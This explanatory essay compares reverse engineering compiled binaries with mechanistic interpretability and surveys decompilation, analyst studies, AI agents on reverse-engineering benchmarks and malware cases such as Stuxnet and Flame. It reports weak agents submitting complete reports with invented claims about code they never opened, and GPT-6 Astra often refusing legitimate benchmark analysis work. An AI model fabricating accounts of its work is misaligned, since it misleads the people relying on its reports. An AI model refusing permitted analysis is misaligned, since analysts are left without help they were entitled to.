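# Reverse engineering compiled programs as a model for understanding neural networks

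## Compiled programs, trained networks and the claim that they can be read alike

In computing, reverse engineering means working out what a program does, and how, without the source code its programmers wrote. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a program in the machine code that a processor runs. Companies usually ship only the binary, so reverse engineers work backwards from that. They use disassembly, which translates machine code into a readable list of processor instructions, and decompilation, which goes further and produces something like the original source code.

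Some AI researchers describe their work as reverse engineering. Like a compiled program, a trained neural network is a large file of numbers that a computer can run, and its makers cannot explain in detail how it arrives at its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah compared this research to reverse engineering a compiled binary and called the comparison "quite a deep analogy", though other researchers dispute this. If Olah is right, researchers can use decades of experience with binaries to judge what interpretability can achieve and how it is likely to go wrong.

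### Who takes binaries apart, and why

Much of the demand for reverse engineering comes from security. People who write malicious software do not hand over the source code, so defenders have to work from the binary. The US National Security Agency built the reverse engineering tool Ghidra for such work, and the agency's short description of it, *GHIDRA*, mentions analyzing malicious code and searching for vulnerabilities in networks and systems. Reverse engineering is also used to make programs compatible. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) lets a lawful user decompile parts of a program without the owner's permission where this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it, and voids any contract term to the contrary.

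Antonio Bianchi of Purdue University told the University of California, Santa Barbara, that many trucks, aircraft and medical devices run on software whose source code nobody can find or rebuild. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) describes the US defence research agency's tools for repairing old military software directly in binary form.

*Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?* (Kolsek, 2017) compares two versions of a 17-year-old component of Microsoft Office. Five functions had changed, yet every function matched between the versions was still at the same address. A compiler would hardly ever produce that result from edited source code, so Kolsek concluded that someone at Microsoft had overwritten the machine instructions by hand. Readers of the post speculated about why. Some guessed that the source code had been lost, while one who claimed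 to have made similar patches at Microsoft said that fully rebuilding an old program means recreating all of its tests.

Having the source code does not guarantee understanding. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three defence bodies, says that manufacturers build software much faster than they learn to understand it, and it counts AI systems as software.

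### What a compiler discards and what it keeps

The widely used compiler GCC works in up to four stages, according to its manual page *Options Controlling the Kind of Output*. Preprocessing first expands abbreviations in the program's text and removes the comments. Compilation proper turns the result into assembly, a written form of processor instructions. The assembler converts each assembly file into an object file of machine code, and the linker joins the object files into one executable program.

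The C line `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += price[i];` adds up a list of prices. A compiler replaces these words, which the processor doesn't need, with a handful of instructions that read four bytes from memory, add them to a running sum, move four bytes along, compare the position with a limit and jump back if there is more to read. Nothing in the binary records that the numbers are prices, and only the four-byte step shows that they form a list of whole numbers. A `while` loop with different variable names could compile to exactly the same instructions.

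Nobody can count on recovering a program's original source code from its binary. *SoK* (2026), a review of attempts to do this with language models, attributes the difficulty to the fact that different source texts can compile to the same binary. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, list what compilation loses. Names, comments and most information about types (whether a value is a number, a piece of text or an address) disappear or survive only in part. Loops and conditions become jumps, and data structures become arithmetic on addresses. Optimisation, which is meant to make the program faster or smaller, makes the source harder still to recover. The compiler may copy the body of one function into another (inlining) or write out a loop's contents several times (unrolling).

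Compiled programs often keep their function names in a symbol table, a list of names and addresses inside the file. Companies commonly remove this table, which produces a stripped binary. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows the same piece of database code decompiled with and without the table. With the table, the functions have names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`, so a reader can quickly guess the code's purpose. In the stripped version, they have labels such as `sub_FFB80` and `sub_100390`, which the decompiler generates from their addresses.

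The behaviour remains, and the binary can be a better record of it than the source code. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, 2005) takes its title from the slogan "What You See Is Not What You eXecute". Its first example is a login program that overwrites a password in memory with zeros before releasing the memory. An optimising compiler may delete the overwriting step because the program never reads those zeros. The password then stays in memory, and someone who reads only the source code can't see the flaw.

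In another of their examples, the programmer never gave a variable a value. An analyst reading the C source can conclude only that the function returns 1 or 2. In the machine code from one Microsoft compiler, the instruction that reserves space for the variable happens to fill it with 5, so the function always returns 1. C does not specify what happens in such cases, so the result depends on the compiler's output. "Exact behaviour" therefore means the behaviour of this binary on this kind of processor, with these libraries, and it may differ from what the programmer intended.

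Static analysis means studying a program without running it. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe an automatic static analyser as covering all possible inputs together by tracking sets of values, such as "some number between 0 and 255". The results are often vague. Dynamic analysis means running the program and watching what it does. This gives exact values and lets the analyst see where a jump leads when the program computes the destination as it runs, which is hard to establish statically. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes decompilers that use evidence from such runs. However, a run shows only what happened on one input, and a malicious function may stay inactive throughout.

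### What training produces

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative results with zero. The value a is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to later neurons. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the network computes. Researchers usually count the constants b among them. Activations are the intermediate values for one input, so they change with every picture or sentence while the weights stay the same.

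Nobody writes a neural network's weights, which start as random values. A computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this a vast number of times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge from it.

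Researchers who look inside trained networks find parts they can name. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, though sometimes a single neuron is enough. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cars. It receives input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its weights excite it when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, because networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, a condition called superposition. Researchers also have no settled definition of a feature. Olah does not want to restrict the word to properties that humans understand, but admits to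 having no compelling alternative.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that carry out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a car from its windows and wheels. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that set out the idea, defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. More recent work requires evidence that the parts perform the computation. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a circuit must be sufficient to produce the behaviour being studied.

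*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports one such test on small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers found neurons for simple properties, such as how deeply a list is nested. To check a circuit, they replaced the activation of each neuron outside it with that neuron's average, and the model did its task as well as before. When they deleted the few parts inside the circuit, performance collapsed. This is good evidence about those tasks in those models, but ordinary networks are not trained to have mostly zero weights.

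*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods need activations from actual runs. These methods therefore resemble dynamic analysis, which studies a program as it runs. The paper gives a language model only the weights of another network, as text, with no means of running it. This task is closer to static analysis, which studies a program's code without running it.

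### Olah's table and the argument about inputs

The comparison predates 2022. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*,上showed a network as a program with lines such as `is_wheel = ???`, and *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compared weights to compiled assembly instructions. The 2022 essay lists the correspondences in a table, given here in slightly simplified wording.

| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
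|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Memory (the program's state) | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or feature direction |

A network's architecture fixes how many layers it has and which operations they perform. The architecture corresponds to the processor because both can run many different programs, and the weights determine which one the network runs.

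Olah uses the table to answer an old worry about interpretability, that the number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input. InceptionV1 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are 256^150,528 possible pictures, a number with more than 360,000 digits. No one can understand the network by checking what it does with each picture. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, or only inputs close to one picture, but this leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Limiting the inputs to realistic pictures still leaves far too many, because almost any object can enter a photograph from any side. For this reason, Olah gave up an earlier view that realistic pictures were enough to consider.

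Ordinary programs, like neural networks, can have too many possible inputs to test one by one, but people can still understand them by reading their code. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2^128 different pairs, yet anyone who reads its one `add` instruction knows the result for every pair. Code is what Olah calls a "non-exponential description" of behaviour, meaning that its length does not grow with the number of possible inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, so a person who could read them would know what the network does on inputs that no one has tried.

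To understand the statement `y = x + 5`, one has to know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide a program's memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Similarly, a neural network's weight only describes how one activation affects another, so understanding it requires knowing what those activations represent. Olah concludes that interpretability researchers must divide activations into separately understandable features, and that this is arguably the central task of the field.

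The argument shows that a description of manageable size exists, but not that anyone can understand it. A table of a billion unrelated numbers is also a finite description. The case therefore depends on the weights having a structure that people can understand, which Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the core hypothesis of the field. Nanda also concedes that this hypothesis is hard to falsify, because when researchers fail to understand a network, the network may be incomprehensible or they may not yet be skilled enough.

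The answer matters because researchers in both fields want to make claims that hold for all inputs, which tests on selected inputs cannot establish. Static analysis tools for ordinary programs try to determine whether a program can ever reach a bad state. In the 2023 talk, Olah described a similar but distant goal for AI safety, which is to be able to state that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation.

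### The source code that never existed

Olah's table has no row for source code. According to the talk, software goes from goals to source code to binary, whereas training goes from a goal straight to the weights. Someone writing a decompiler can rely on a person having divided the original program into functions, loops and variables so that they could read it. Training rewards a network for accurate output, and Nanda points out that nothing in that process pushes the network towards being legible to people.

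The gap also changes what a finished explanation would look like. In Olah's view, "the weights are the code", and the work is to label them until they make sense. He does not expect to turn a network into a Python program. One neuron in InceptionV1 is named 4C447, which is about as uninformative as the name `sub_FFB80` for a function in a compiled program. Once researchers know what such neurons respond to, they can read the connections between them. Olah thinks there is no simpler account of the car detector than that it responds to windows above wheels.

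How far the experience with binaries carries over depends partly on whether a network can be fully understood and how much work that would take. Nanda expects researchers to make out the broad outline of a model's reasoning, but thinks that explaining 99.9% of its performance would probably mean dealing with a long tail of miscellaneous rules of thumb. Olah guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but admits to knowing little about reverse engineering ordinary software.

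Decompiled code can be checked for correctness in ways that an explanation of an ordinary trained network cannot. Researchers who build decompilers can compile a program themselves, decompile it and compare the result with the original source code. Of the 116 studies of machine-learning decompilation methods that Shimane and colleagues examined, 89 support their claims by matching the output against a reference. Abusabha and Hwang describe a stricter standard, under which a decompilation is perfect if the recovered source code compiles to the same bytes as the original binary. An ordinary trained network has no source code to compare an explanation with, and no compiler would turn the explanation back into the network's weights.

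## How analysts study an unknown program and how long it takes

Reverse engineers rarely read all of an unfamiliar binary. Even a modest program contains more machine code than one person can study closely, so much of the skill is deciding what to skip. Analysts usually try to answer a particular question, such as whether the program steals passwords, and stop once they can.

Analysts can investigate a binary successfully and still leave most of the program unexplained, so the time they take is a poor guide to how long it would take to understand the whole program. This limits what interpretability researchers can learn from analysts' experience. To reach Olah's goal of ruling out a behaviour in every situation, researchers would have to account for every part of a model that could produce it.

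### From a first look to an answer

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, asked 16 reverse engineers to choose a program they had recently analysed and repeat the work while sharing their screens. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average. The original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

The participants began with an overview, forming a rough idea of what the program did and which parts deserved attention. An analyst can learn a lot at this stage from readable text in the file and from the system functions the program calls. The participants then scanned the promising parts for familiar patterns, which the researchers call beacons. For instance, a function that requests a secure random number and then shifts a lot of bits is probably doing encryption, and an analyst who recognises this doesn't need to read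 it line by line.

Scanning gave the participants guesses, which they tested in focused experiments. Suppose an analyst sees a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. An attacker might be able to overwrite neighbouring memory, but only if text too long for that space can reach the call. To find out, the analyst can trace where the text comes from or run the program with a very long input. The answer tends to raise new questions, so the participants alternated between scanning and experiments until they reached their goal. They mostly used static analysis for the overview and scanning, and ran the program for the experiments.

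Sixteen people retracing past work can show how reverse engineers proceed, but not how common each habit is or whether it helps. They also knew the outcome, which may have made their process look more direct than it was. Votipka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants working with decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about malware.

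### What experts leave unread

*RE-Mind*, by Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, measured what people look at when they analyse a binary. The researchers gave 39 novices and 33 experts disassembled binaries to study in a web browser, with no decompiler and no way to run the code. The page blurred everything except the block of instructions under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record how long each person spent on each block. Participants spent 272 hours in total on two exercises, or nearly four hours per person.

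Experts visited fewer blocks than novices did, and they took less than two seconds to dismiss 22% of those blocks. Novices kept returning to the same code, whereas experts got more out of their first visit. Novices were also more likely to explore across a program's functions, while experts tended to follow calls from one function into another. Mantovani and colleagues compare the experts to chess masters, who consider a handful of good moves instead of all the legal ones. The blurring probably slowed everyone down and prevented quick glances around the screen, so the exact times matter less than the differences between the groups.

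Which parts of a program an analyst can safely skip depends on the job. *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Miuyin Yong Wong and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 21 professional analysts at 18 companies and identifies five common workflows among analysts with different objectives. An analyst who needs to block a malicious file can stop after confirming that it is malicious and working out how to recognise it, while one who wants to know who is behind an attack has to read much further into the same file.

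### Language models as assistants

Analysts can also decide what to read by having a language model summarise functions first. Basque, Doria and colleagues tested this in *Decompiling the Synergy* with 24 self-described experts and 24 novices. Each person analysed two small binaries in IDA Pro, a widely used disassembler and decompiler. On one of them, chosen at random, they could ask a language model to summarise functions, suggest names or look for vulnerabilities.

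One binary, RPC, was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other, Secrets, was an encrypted file manager. Each contained a secret text, and participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could obtain it. Two researchers marked each explanation out of eight, with seven points for particular discoveries, such as recognising an encryption algorithm, and one for a fully correct solution. They divided each score by the time the participant took and called the result the understanding rate.

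With a language model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% before rounding, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts hardly improved, and the results for individual functions suggest why. Experts with a model got through several well-known algorithms much faster, but they took more than three times as long on two functions with logic written specially for the test. The models could apparently recognise standard code but were much less useful for code that nobody had seen before.

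Three participants reported a nonexistent vulnerability in RPC after a model suggested it, and they spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned. Models added many names and comments to the code, but these were not associated with better understanding. Names and comments that participants wrote themselves were, although this may only mean that people who understand more also write more. Basque and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025 with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the finding that experts did not improve may not hold for current models.

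Participants decided when to stop, and the experts stopped after a little over an hour on average. They scored 5.4 out of 8 on RPC and 4.2 on Secrets. Some had probably given up, but many evidently thought they had finished analyzing a program of under 500 lines when they had missed a good part of what the researchers asked about.

### AI agents and people on the same two binaries

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., October 2026) compared these people with AI agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and operate tools by themselves. Nine models analysed RPC and Secrets five times each through IDA Pro, but could not run the programs. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the analyses on the seven discovery points, and its marks matched those of human markers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 decisions.

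| | RPC, points out of 7 | Secrets, points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten top-ranked people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The researchers could rule out that any of the three models in the table was more than one point worse than the top-ranked people on either binary. The other six models did not pass this test on both binaries, and two of them scored zero on RPC in every run. The three successful models took an average of 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, compared with 75.0 and 46.6 for the top-ranked people.

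Doria and colleagues selected these ten people by ranking all 48 participants in the earlier experiment by points per minute, separately for each binary. They are therefore not the ten highest scorers in the study, let alone the best reverse engineers in the world. About half of the 48 had a language model's help on any given binary, so the human group probably includes people who used one. It is also puzzling that the group took longer on RPC than the average of about 68 minutes for all 48 participants, since it was selected partly for speed. The agents were clearly faster, but the ratio of seven to one deserves little weight.

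Two small binaries can't show whether agents would do as well on ordinary software. Each has only 26 functions, and neither contains the protection that malware authors add to frustrate analysts. The source code was public before some of the models finished training, so the researchers could not rule out that those models had seen it, although the marking scheme and the participants' answers had never been public.

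In the recordings, the successful agents worked quite differently from people. On RPC, 82% of their moves in a typical session went to a function with no direct connection to the previous one, compared with 7% for the top-ranked people. Only 8% of the agents' function views were repeat visits, compared with 86% for people. Both groups viewed nearly all of the program. People also renamed functions and wrote comments, which the best agents never did even though they had the tools. An agent has less need of notes because it can keep all the code it has fetched in its context window, the text that a model can take into account at once.

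This method stops working when the program doesn't fit in the context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries and compared their length with context windows of a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The decompiled code was too long to fit for 1.9% of the programs that come with Linux and 39.1% of popular Windows applications. For programs of that size, an agent has to choose what to read and remember, as a person does.

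When weak agents failed, their reports could easily mislead a reader. In 17 runs the agent scored zero. In 12 of these it made at most two useful requests to IDA Pro, yet it still handed in a complete report, with invented claims about code it had never opened. Some weaker models did much better when they no longer had to operate the tools. Gemma 4, which can run on a single graphics processor, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 points on RPC when the researchers gave it all the decompiled code at once. Part of what looks like a lack of understanding is therefore difficulty finding and collecting the code.

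### SRE-Bench and the jump in September 2026

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a test with much larger programs. Reverse engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours on it. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines of source code, and kept them private. The researchers compiled the programs in different ways and added protection to some versions, producing 262 binaries.

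Each binary comes with six tasks that a computer can mark. For a file compressor, the agent receives only the half that packs files and must write a program that unpacks six archives without a single wrong byte. For a game, it must find six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. For the malware, which is harmless by design, it must write a tool that removes the malware's effects without damaging other files. The remaining binaries use an encrypted network protocol or control a fictional microcontroller. An agent fully solves a binary only if it completes all six tasks.

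In a small experiment, the researchers gave two models three file compressors, each compiled in eight ways. Both models fully solved every version of a private 1,100-line compressor, in seven minutes or less on average. They also solved every version of a well-known public compressor with about 200 changed lines, in about ten minutes. On the third, a large private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the eight versions and needed 95 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 solved only three. Good results on small or familiar programs, including the two that Doria and colleagues used, may therefore be weak evidence of how models perform on large, unfamiliar ones.

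At the start of September 2026, most agents still failed on these binaries. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in Vals AI's public ranking, *SRE Bench* (2026). It fully solved 66% of the network binaries and 44% of the file compressors, but only 8% of the malware and none of the games. Its overall rate was 31.5% of the runs that Spence and colleagues could mark. The results changed abruptly when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* dates to 3 September.

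| Model and conditions | Fully solved in one attempt | Fully solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Public versions, with safeguards and a limit of six hours* | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | not tested |
| *Internal versions, without safeguards or a spending limit* | | |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
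| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same two internal figures for the new model. Comparing its 88.0% with the earlier 31.5% exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better under internal conditions. Results also depend heavily on how much reasoning a model is allowed, with GPT-5.6 Sol solving 5.8% of the binaries at the medium setting and 55.8% at the highest.

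The public figure for GPT-6 Astra has a different weakness. The model often refused to work for safety reasons, and the researchers could mark only 181 of its 262 runs. None of the marked runs involved a game or the microcontroller. If every unmarked run counted as a failure, the rate would be 57% instead of 82.3%. For an analyst with a suspicious file, a refusal is as unhelpful as a wrong answer. The internal results show that the model could do most of this work when it didn't refuse, although it solved only 36% of the games written in Rust on the first attempt.

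An analyst also can't use the success rate within four attempts directly, because it counts a binary as solved if at least one of four submissions was correct, as judged by a marking program that exists only in the test. On 69 of the 262 binaries, GPT-6 Astra produced both correct and incorrect submissions under internal conditions. With a real unknown program, someone would have to work out which submissions were correct. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could do so itself.

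DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the project, took the early results as a sign that agents match patterns more than they reason about what code means. Compiler optimisation had little effect on the stronger models. Removing the names of functions and variables lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71%, so they evidently depended on them. But GPT-6 Astra scored as well without names as with them, and its score barely fell when the researchers added protection, which nearly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score. DAPLab's interpretation may be right about the weaker models, but these results do not support it for the strongest.

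GPT-6 Astra's public version averaged 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary, compared with 88 minutes and $42.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody timed people on the same binaries, but at the pace of the 39-minute experiment with short snippets, a person would take more than 70 hours to read 16,900 lines. This estimate is rough because a skilled analyst would skip much of the code, and the rest might be harder than the snippets.

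### Malware investigations and where they stopped

Analysts of real malware don't get a list of six tasks and may not know what to look for. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes the analysis of fast16, a malicious program that the researcher Vitaly Kamluk presented at the Black Hat Asia conference. Kamluk needed three weeks of full-time work to understand it. Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed when they worked alone. At best, they mistook fast16 for a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, and then could not abandon that idea. Most human experts had also made this mistake at first.

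A less experienced reverse engineer needed only eight to ten hours for the work with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants. Some of the time saved may have come from knowing what Kamluk had already found. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their failure to work alone does not show what agents could do by the end of 2026.

The best-known investigations took place before such help existed. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet, a program of about 500 kilobytes that spread between Windows computers. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec did much of the published analysis. Within weeks, analysts knew that Stuxnet looked for Siemens software that controls industrial machinery. They could see that it altered the machinery's instructions, but they did not know what kind of factory it targeted.

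Identifying Stuxnet's target required knowledge from outside the binary. Stuxnet checked for certain identification numbers, and a Dutch specialist in industrial networks helped Symantec understand what such numbers meant. They belonged to devices, made by one company in Finland and one in Iran, that set the speed of electric motors. In November 2010, five months after Stuxnet was discovered, Symantec reported that it looked for motors running at very high speeds and then changed those speeds. This fitted the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium.

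Even then, analysts had not explained one part of Stuxnet, the code for attacking a second type of Siemens controller, which was incomplete and did not run. They learned what it was for only from an older version of Stuxnet, which Symantec described in February 2013. In that version the attack worked, by closing valves on the centrifuges.

Analysts understood what one part of the program Duqu did before they knew how it was written. A laboratory at Budapest University of Technology discovered Duqu in 2011. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky could describe the functions of the part that communicated with the attackers' servers, but its machine code did not look like the output of any compiler they knew. On 7 March 2012 they asked the public to help identify the programming language. Less than two weeks later, using readers' suggestions, they concluded that it was ordinary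 C, written in an unusual style and compiled with a Microsoft compiler. This gave them a better idea of the programmers' habits, but they had not needed it to explain what Duqu did.

Flame, which Kaspersky announced in May 2012, was too large for a quick and complete analysis. With all its components it came to almost 20 megabytes, about 40 times the size of Stuxnet. Kaspersky wrote that understanding all the code would probably take a year, while Alexander Gostev, one of its leading analysts, told *Wired* that it would take ten. Such different estimates from one company suggest that nobody had a sound basis for them. Kaspersky could still report within days that Flame recorded conversations, took screenshots and copied documents, which was what potential victims most needed to know. Recovering an entire program, as in the decompilation projects described later, takes much longer.

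Analysts established that Gauss, a program Kaspersky announced in August 2012, stole passwords and bank account details, mainly in the Middle East. But they could not read the payload in one component, because it is encrypted and the key is not in the file. Gauss calculates the key from the names of folders on the computer where it is running, so only a computer with the right combination of names will produce it. The calculation scrambles the result 10,000 times to make guessing slow. Kaspersky's researchers understood this procedure completely, but they tried millions of combinations without success and asked cryptographers for help. More than ten years later, nobody had published what the payload does.

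## Turning machine code back into source code

The people and AI agents who analysed RPC and Secrets used IDA Pro, which includes a decompiler, so they did not have to read raw machine code. Anyone who relies on such a tool needs to know which parts of its output come straight from the binary and which are guesses. Telling them apart became harder when language models began to write decompiled code, because their output rarely shows which parts are guesses.

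According to Shimane and colleagues, programmers built the earliest decompilers in the 1960s to move software between different kinds of computer. Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 doctoral thesis divided the work into stages that many decompilers still follow. The commercial Hex-Rays decompiler, which works inside IDA Pro, made C-like output the standard after 2007, and the NSA released Ghidra as open source in 2019. Analysts also use the commercial Binary Ninja and the open-source angr.

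### From bytes to a control-flow graph

This C function adds up `n` prices stored in an array, a list whose values sit next to each other in memory.

```c
int sum_prices(int price[], int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        total += price[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

Stanford Computer Science's *Introduction to Assembly* gives ten x86-64 instructions for the same function with different names. The names don't affect the instructions. Registers such as `eax` are small storage slots in the processor. When the function starts, `rdi` holds the array's address and `esi` the number of values.

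| Address | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 401136 | `mov $0x0,%eax` | Set `eax` to 0 |
| 40113b | `mov $0x0,%edx` | Set `edx` to 0 |
| 401140 | `cmp %esi,%eax` | Compare `eax` with `esi` |
| 401142 | `jge 40114f` | If `eax` is at least `esi`, jump to 40114f |
| 401144 | `movslq %eax,%rcx` | Copy `eax` to `rcx`, widened to 64 bits |
| 401147 | `add (%rdi,%rcx,4),%edx` | Add the four-byte value at address `rdi` + 4 × `rcx` to `edx` |
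| 40114a | `add $0x1,%eax` | Add 1 to `eax` |
| 40114d | `jmp 401140` | Jump back to 401140 |
| 40114f | `mov %edx,%eax` | Copy `edx` to `eax` |
| 401151 | `retq` | Return to the caller |

A disassembler has to produce this list from plain bytes. Text, constants and tables of addresses can sit among the instructions with nothing to mark them as data. Instructions also vary in length, so the disassembler has to start at the right byte. The function begins with the bytes `b8 00 00 00 00 ba 00 00 00 00`, which encode the first two instructions. A disassembler that started one byte late would read the four zero bytes after `b8` as two additions that aren't in the program, before reading the second instruction correctly at 40113b.

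Ghidra avoids most such mistakes by following the paths that the program can take. According to Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine*, the tool starts from a known address, decodes an instruction, works out where execution can go next and adds any new addresses to a list. Working out where execution can go next is difficult when the program calculates a jump's destination as it runs. For example, C's `switch` statement, which chooses between many cases, often compiles to a jump through a table of addresses. angr has a separate step for resolving such tables. No method can separate code from data correctly in every program.

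The disassembler also has to find where each function begins. Call instructions reveal many starting addresses. To find the rest, tools can look for typical opening instructions, such as a pair that saves the register `rbp` and then gives it a new value. The example function doesn't begin with that pair, so this search would miss it.

The decompiler then groups the instructions into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish. The example has four: a set-up block (the first two instructions), a test (the next two), a loop body (the four starting at 401144) and an exit (the last two). The set-up leads to the test, the test leads to either the body or the exit, and the body leads back to the test. These blocks and the connections between them form the control-flow graph.

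### From the graph to C

Most decompilers do the rest of their work in a simpler internal language, called p-code in Ghidra and microcode in Hex-Rays. For each kind of processor, Ghidra has a specification file that maps every machine instruction to p-code operations, so the later stages can treat different processors in much the same way.

The decompiler next tracks how values move through the function. In the example, `eax` holds the counter during the loop and the total at the end, so printing it as one variable would confuse a reader. Decompilers solve this with static single assignment, a notation that gives every newly computed value its own name:

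eax₁ = 0
eax₂ = φ(eax₁, eax₃)
eax₃ = eax₂ + 1
eax₄ = edx₂

The φ means that eax₂ equals eax₁ when execution first reaches the test, and eax₃ every time after that. The values eax₁ to eax₃ feed into one another, so the decompiler can merge them into one variable, the counter. The value eax₄ comes from `edx`, which holds the running total, so it belongs with the variable for the total instead.

Ghidra also deletes results that the program never uses. For example, an addition on this processor sets several flags, single bits that record facts such as whether the result was zero, and most of them have no further effect. Ghidra then simplifies the remaining expressions with a long list of rewriting rules, and it infers each value's type from how the program uses it.

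The decompiler rebuilds loops and branches by looking for known shapes in the graph. *No More Gotos* (2015) illustrates the traditional method, which replaces each shape it recognises with a single node and repeats the search. In the price example, the test and body match a `while` loop and collapse into one node. The remaining three nodes form a simple sequence, so the structure is complete. Because the counter starts at zero and grows by one on each pass, the decompiler can print the `while` loop as a `for` loop.

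When no shape fits, the decompiler prints a `goto`, a bare jump to another line, which makes code hard to follow. In *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, Basque, Bajaj and colleagues argue that decompilers should remove only the `goto`s that the original source lacked. Programmers also write `goto`s themselves, and the paper counts 3,754 in the source code of one version of the Linux kernel.

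### What comes back, and why it is not the original

Given a stripped copy of the price function, a decompiler such as Hex-Rays would return something close to this:

```c
__int64 sub_401136(__int64 a1, int a2) {
    unsigned int v2 = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < a2; ++i)
        v2 += *(_DWORD *)(a1 + 4LL * i);
    return v2;
}
```

| In the source | In the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add `n` four-byte values, starting from zero | The same calculation | Recovered exactly |
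| `n` and `i` can be negative | `int`, which can be negative | Recovered exactly, because `jge` compares signed numbers |
| `total` can be negative | `unsigned int`, which cannot | Guessed wrongly, because `add` works the same way for both |
| The result has 32 bits | `__int64`, which has 64 | Guessed wrongly |
| Two parameters | `a1` and `a2` | Guessed correctly, from the registers that the function reads before setting them |
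| A `for` loop | A `for` loop | Guessed correctly, although `while` was equally possible |
| `price` is an array | A number used to calculate addresses | Lost, except for the four-byte step |
| `sum_prices`, `price`, `n`, `total` | `sub_401136`, `a1`, `a2`, `v2` | Lost |

The name `i` matches the original only by coincidence, because Hex-Rays often gives that name to loop counters. The wrong types are harmless here because the returned bits are the same, but the address arithmetic soon becomes hard to read. *FidelityGPT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a decompiler turning `arr[len-1]`, the last value in an array, into `*(_DWORD *)(4LL * a2 - 4 + a1)`.

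Even a better algorithm could not recover the original source code, because the compiler could have produced the same ten instructions from a `while` loop or from `total = total + *(price + i)`. But the binary determines what the processor will do, so any of these versions would reproduce the behaviour. A decompiler only has to find one of them, preferably one that people can read.

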